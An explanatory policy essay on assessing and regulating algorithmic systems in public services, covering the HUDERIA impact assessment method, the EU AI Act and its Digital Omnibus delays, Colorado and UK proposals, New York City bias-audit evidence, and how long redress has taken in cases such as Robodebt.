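The SyRI court wanted someone to consider the whole system before officials used it. A human rights impact assessment is a structured way to do that. The Council of Europe's AI committee adopted one method, HUDERIA, as non-binding guidance in November 2024. It has four parts, and an invented example shows how they work together.

A city-owned water company has 20,000 customers who are behind with their bills. It wants to buy a statistical model that predicts who will not pay, and let software restrict the supply of the 1,000 customers with the highest scores each month.

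HUDERIA starts with the context: what the system is for, what data it uses, where it will operate, and whether the risks justify a full assessment. Here they clearly do, because people need water to live. The company also learns that the model uses only payment records, which don't show which homes contain a baby or someone who is ill.

Next, the company consults the people it might harm and those who know their problems. A debt adviser points out that in some buildings the landlord holds the water account, so tenants who have paid their rent on time would lose their water if the landlord didn't pay the bill.

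In the third part, the company rates each harm by how serious it is, how many people it would affect, whether it is reversible, and how likely it is. To estimate these, it runs the model on last year's records without acting on the results. Of the 1,000 customers with the highest scores, 550 paid within three months anyway, so more than half of the restrictions would have been unnecessary. A survey suggests that 40 of the 1,000 homes contain an infant or a seriously ill person, which would mean restricting water to up to 480 such homes a year. The company can turn the water back on within an hour, but this would not reverse an infection caused by the restriction.

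The last part of the assessment is a plan to avoid harms where possible, reduce the rest, and repair or compensate for any that still happen. The company drops the automatic restrictions and uses the scores to decide whom to phone first about a payment plan. Staff must visit a home before restricting its water supply and may never reduce it below a basic flow. Customers whose supply is restricted by mistake have it restored the same day and receive a fixed payment. The company repeats the assessment whenever the model changes or complaints reveal a new problem, and must be willing to abandon the model if the risks stay too high.

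### What Article 27 of the AI Act requires

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require some organisations to do a shorter assessment. It applies to public bodies and private providers of public services for most of the systems that the Act lists as high-risk, and to anyone who uses AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. Before first using a system, they must describe how they will use it, for how long and how often, whom it may harm and how, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must then report the results to a regulator. Unlike HUDERIA, Article 27 does not require them to consult the people affected.

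It is unclear whether the water company would have to do this, and the company could argue that it does not. The Act's list includes AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, but a model that identifies debtors is not a safety component. Its output might count as a credit score, since the Act's preamble justifies regulating credit scores partly because they can determine who gets electricity.

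The gap is bigger for AI that helps run water pumps. Such AI can be listed as high-risk and have to meet the Act's technical requirements, but Article 27 exempts the entire category from the fundamental rights impact assessment. The UN's warning about whole populations losing water concerns these systems.

### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act's first bans have applied since February 2025. They cover manipulative techniques that cause serious harm, social scoring, predicting crimes purely from a person's profile, and collecting images of faces indiscriminately from the internet to build recognition databases. Employers and schools may not use AI to read people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live face recognition in public only for certain serious purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. The ban on using AI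 to make sexual images without consent has applied since 2 December 2026. A company that breaks these bans can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide turnover.

The high-risk list covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, policing, migration and the courts, as well as public benefits, credit and emergency calls. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep records and make human oversight possible.

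These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a week before that date, a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, National Law Review reported. For high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the deadline is 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Under the Act's transitional rules, the duties will not apply to many systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly.

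One of the amendments may help to expose discrimination. It widens the legal basis for using sensitive personal data to look for bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Britain's benefits department could test its model for only one protected trait because it lacked data on the others.

Even in full force, the Act will not cover many of the systems that have done the most damage. Its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so Robodebt, Michigan's MiDAS and an ordinary prepayment meter would fall outside it. The Act also gives victims no new right to compensation. They can complain to a regulator and, in some cases, demand an explanation, as credit applicants already can. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI.

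### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. States that join must assess the risks of AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, document systems that significantly affect people's rights, and give people a way to challenge those systems. The treaty applies to public authorities and companies acting for them. Each state decides how to address the risks from other companies' AI, and activities that protect national security are exempt.

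The convention takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. Britain has signed but not ratified it, according to Rijo (2026) in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. Unlike the European Convention on Human Rights, the treaty has no court where individuals can bring a case.

### Colorado's second attempt

In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by algorithms in areas such as hiring, housing and lending. The law never took effect because the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original was due to start (Morrison Foerster, *Colorado Hits Reset*, 2026).

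Colorado's new AI law drops the 2024 law's duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It keeps requirements for notice, record-keeping and human review (Constangy, *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*). These requirements apply when software materially influences an important decision about a person, including those on loans, insurance and essential government services. The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

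Many people in the cases above could not find out why they had lost something, and notice and records would still have helped them. But the new law gives a company less reason to fix a biased result it discovers, particularly now that federal agencies have stopped enforcing disparate impact rules.

### Proposals in Britain

Britain has no general AI law. At least 13 regulators cover some aspect of AI (Computer Weekly, *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*), and none can stop a dangerous system before its release. On 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the government to change this with a dedicated AI Bill.

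The committee wants a single independent regulator, prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights, and checks by everyone in the supply chain, including the original developer. It also wants organisations to tell people when they use AI that can significantly affect them. The committee's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), adds that having a human in the process should not by itself count as meaningful human involvement. The most ambitious proposal, according to Rijo, would ban AI powerful enough to escape human control and cause widespread harm.

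The government should have replied by 14 November, but on 1 December campaigners complained that it still had not (Open Rights Group, *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation*, 2026). In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), another parliamentary committee had meanwhile identified some of the same gaps, including liability and redress.

### Do audits change anything?

New York City offers the best test so far of mandatory bias audits. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity.

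To check compliance with New York City's law on bias audits of hiring tools, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as job applicants would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may still have complied, because the law applies only to tools that largely replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. The researchers used the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one.

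The state comptroller, New York's official auditor, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The city's helpline misdirected three quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools. Relying on complaints is badly suited to a harm that applicants can rarely see. Employers with poor results also have a reason not to publish them, since an applicant could use them in court.

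A voluntary audit had more effect. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published error rates for software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese firm Face++ that guessed people's sex from photographs. The software did worst on women with darker skin. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the three companies' software again months later and found that the error rate for these women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not named, still got 31% and 23% of them wrong. Public embarrassment probably helped, though five companies are too few to prove it. The auditors chose the targets, used the same test for all of them and published the results, whereas in New York the employer controls nearly all of this.

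There is little comparable evidence on impact assessments. Nobody seems to have shown that agencies required to carry out these assessments harm fewer people than similar agencies without that requirement.

### How long redress takes

When prevention fails, people have to wait for compensation, often for much longer than the harmful practice lasted.

| Case | Harm under way by | Authorities changed course | Main redress | Years from start to redress |
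|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | 2015 | 2019 | Refunds from 2020, and a A$475 million settlement in 2026 | 5 and 11 |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | 2013 | 2019 | €30,000 payments announced in December 2020, and about €6.9 billion spent by the end of 2025 | 7 |
| MiDAS, Michigan | 2013 | 2015 | $20 million settlement in 2022 | 9 |
| Forced prepayment meters, Britain | 2022 | 2023 | £7.04 million for 46,027 customers, in a review that ended in 2026 | Up to 4 |
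| Ration cards, Telangana | 2016 | 2022, after a court order | 15,471 applications approved by July 2022 | 6 |

Many people wait longer than these figures suggest. Payments to individuals under the second Robodebt settlement start in mid-2028, up to 13 years after the debts were raised. British energy customers did best, partly because a regulator could order suppliers to review their own records, so customers didn't have to sue, although the typical payment was small.

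### The case against stricter rules

Businesses object first to the cost of compliance. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that complying with the AI Act would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value in total. Critics thought this estimate too low. A bank can absorb the cost more easily than a start-up. In Colorado, technology firms warned that the original law would drive companies out of the state (Taft, *Colorado Act Legislation*). The EU's amendments to the AI Act aim to reduce the burden and fix problems with implementing it, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

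Delay can hurt the people whom the rules are meant to protect. In Andhra Pradesh, biometric smartcards raised workers' earnings from a public works programme by 24%. If approval had delayed the cards by a year, poor families would have gone without that money. Regulators rarely hear about such losses, because people don't complain about a benefit they never received. These losses are a good argument for quick decisions and for lighter requirements on low-risk systems, which the British committee also proposes. The argument is weaker for a tool like SyRI, whose benefits nobody had demonstrated.

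New York's experience supports the worry that audits and impact assessments can become mere paperwork. A company can hire a friendly auditor, test a narrow part of its system and publish a reassuring table. A buyer can just as easily write an impact assessment after deciding to buy a system. Such documents can even do harm if they mislead a judge or a journalist into thinking that someone has checked the system properly.

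Finally, opponents say that existing law is enough. It has achieved a lot, but usually only after years of harm, as the dates in the table show, and only once someone had obtained the evidence. Legal challenges ended SyRI under a human rights treaty from 1950 and Robodebt under ordinary benefits law, and Derek Mobley is suing Workday under decades-old discrimination statutes. General laws also apply to software that follows fixed rules, which the AI Act mostly doesn't cover. A duty to tell people when software has influenced a decision, and to keep the records needed to check it, would make these laws easier to use and cost much less than a full approval system.
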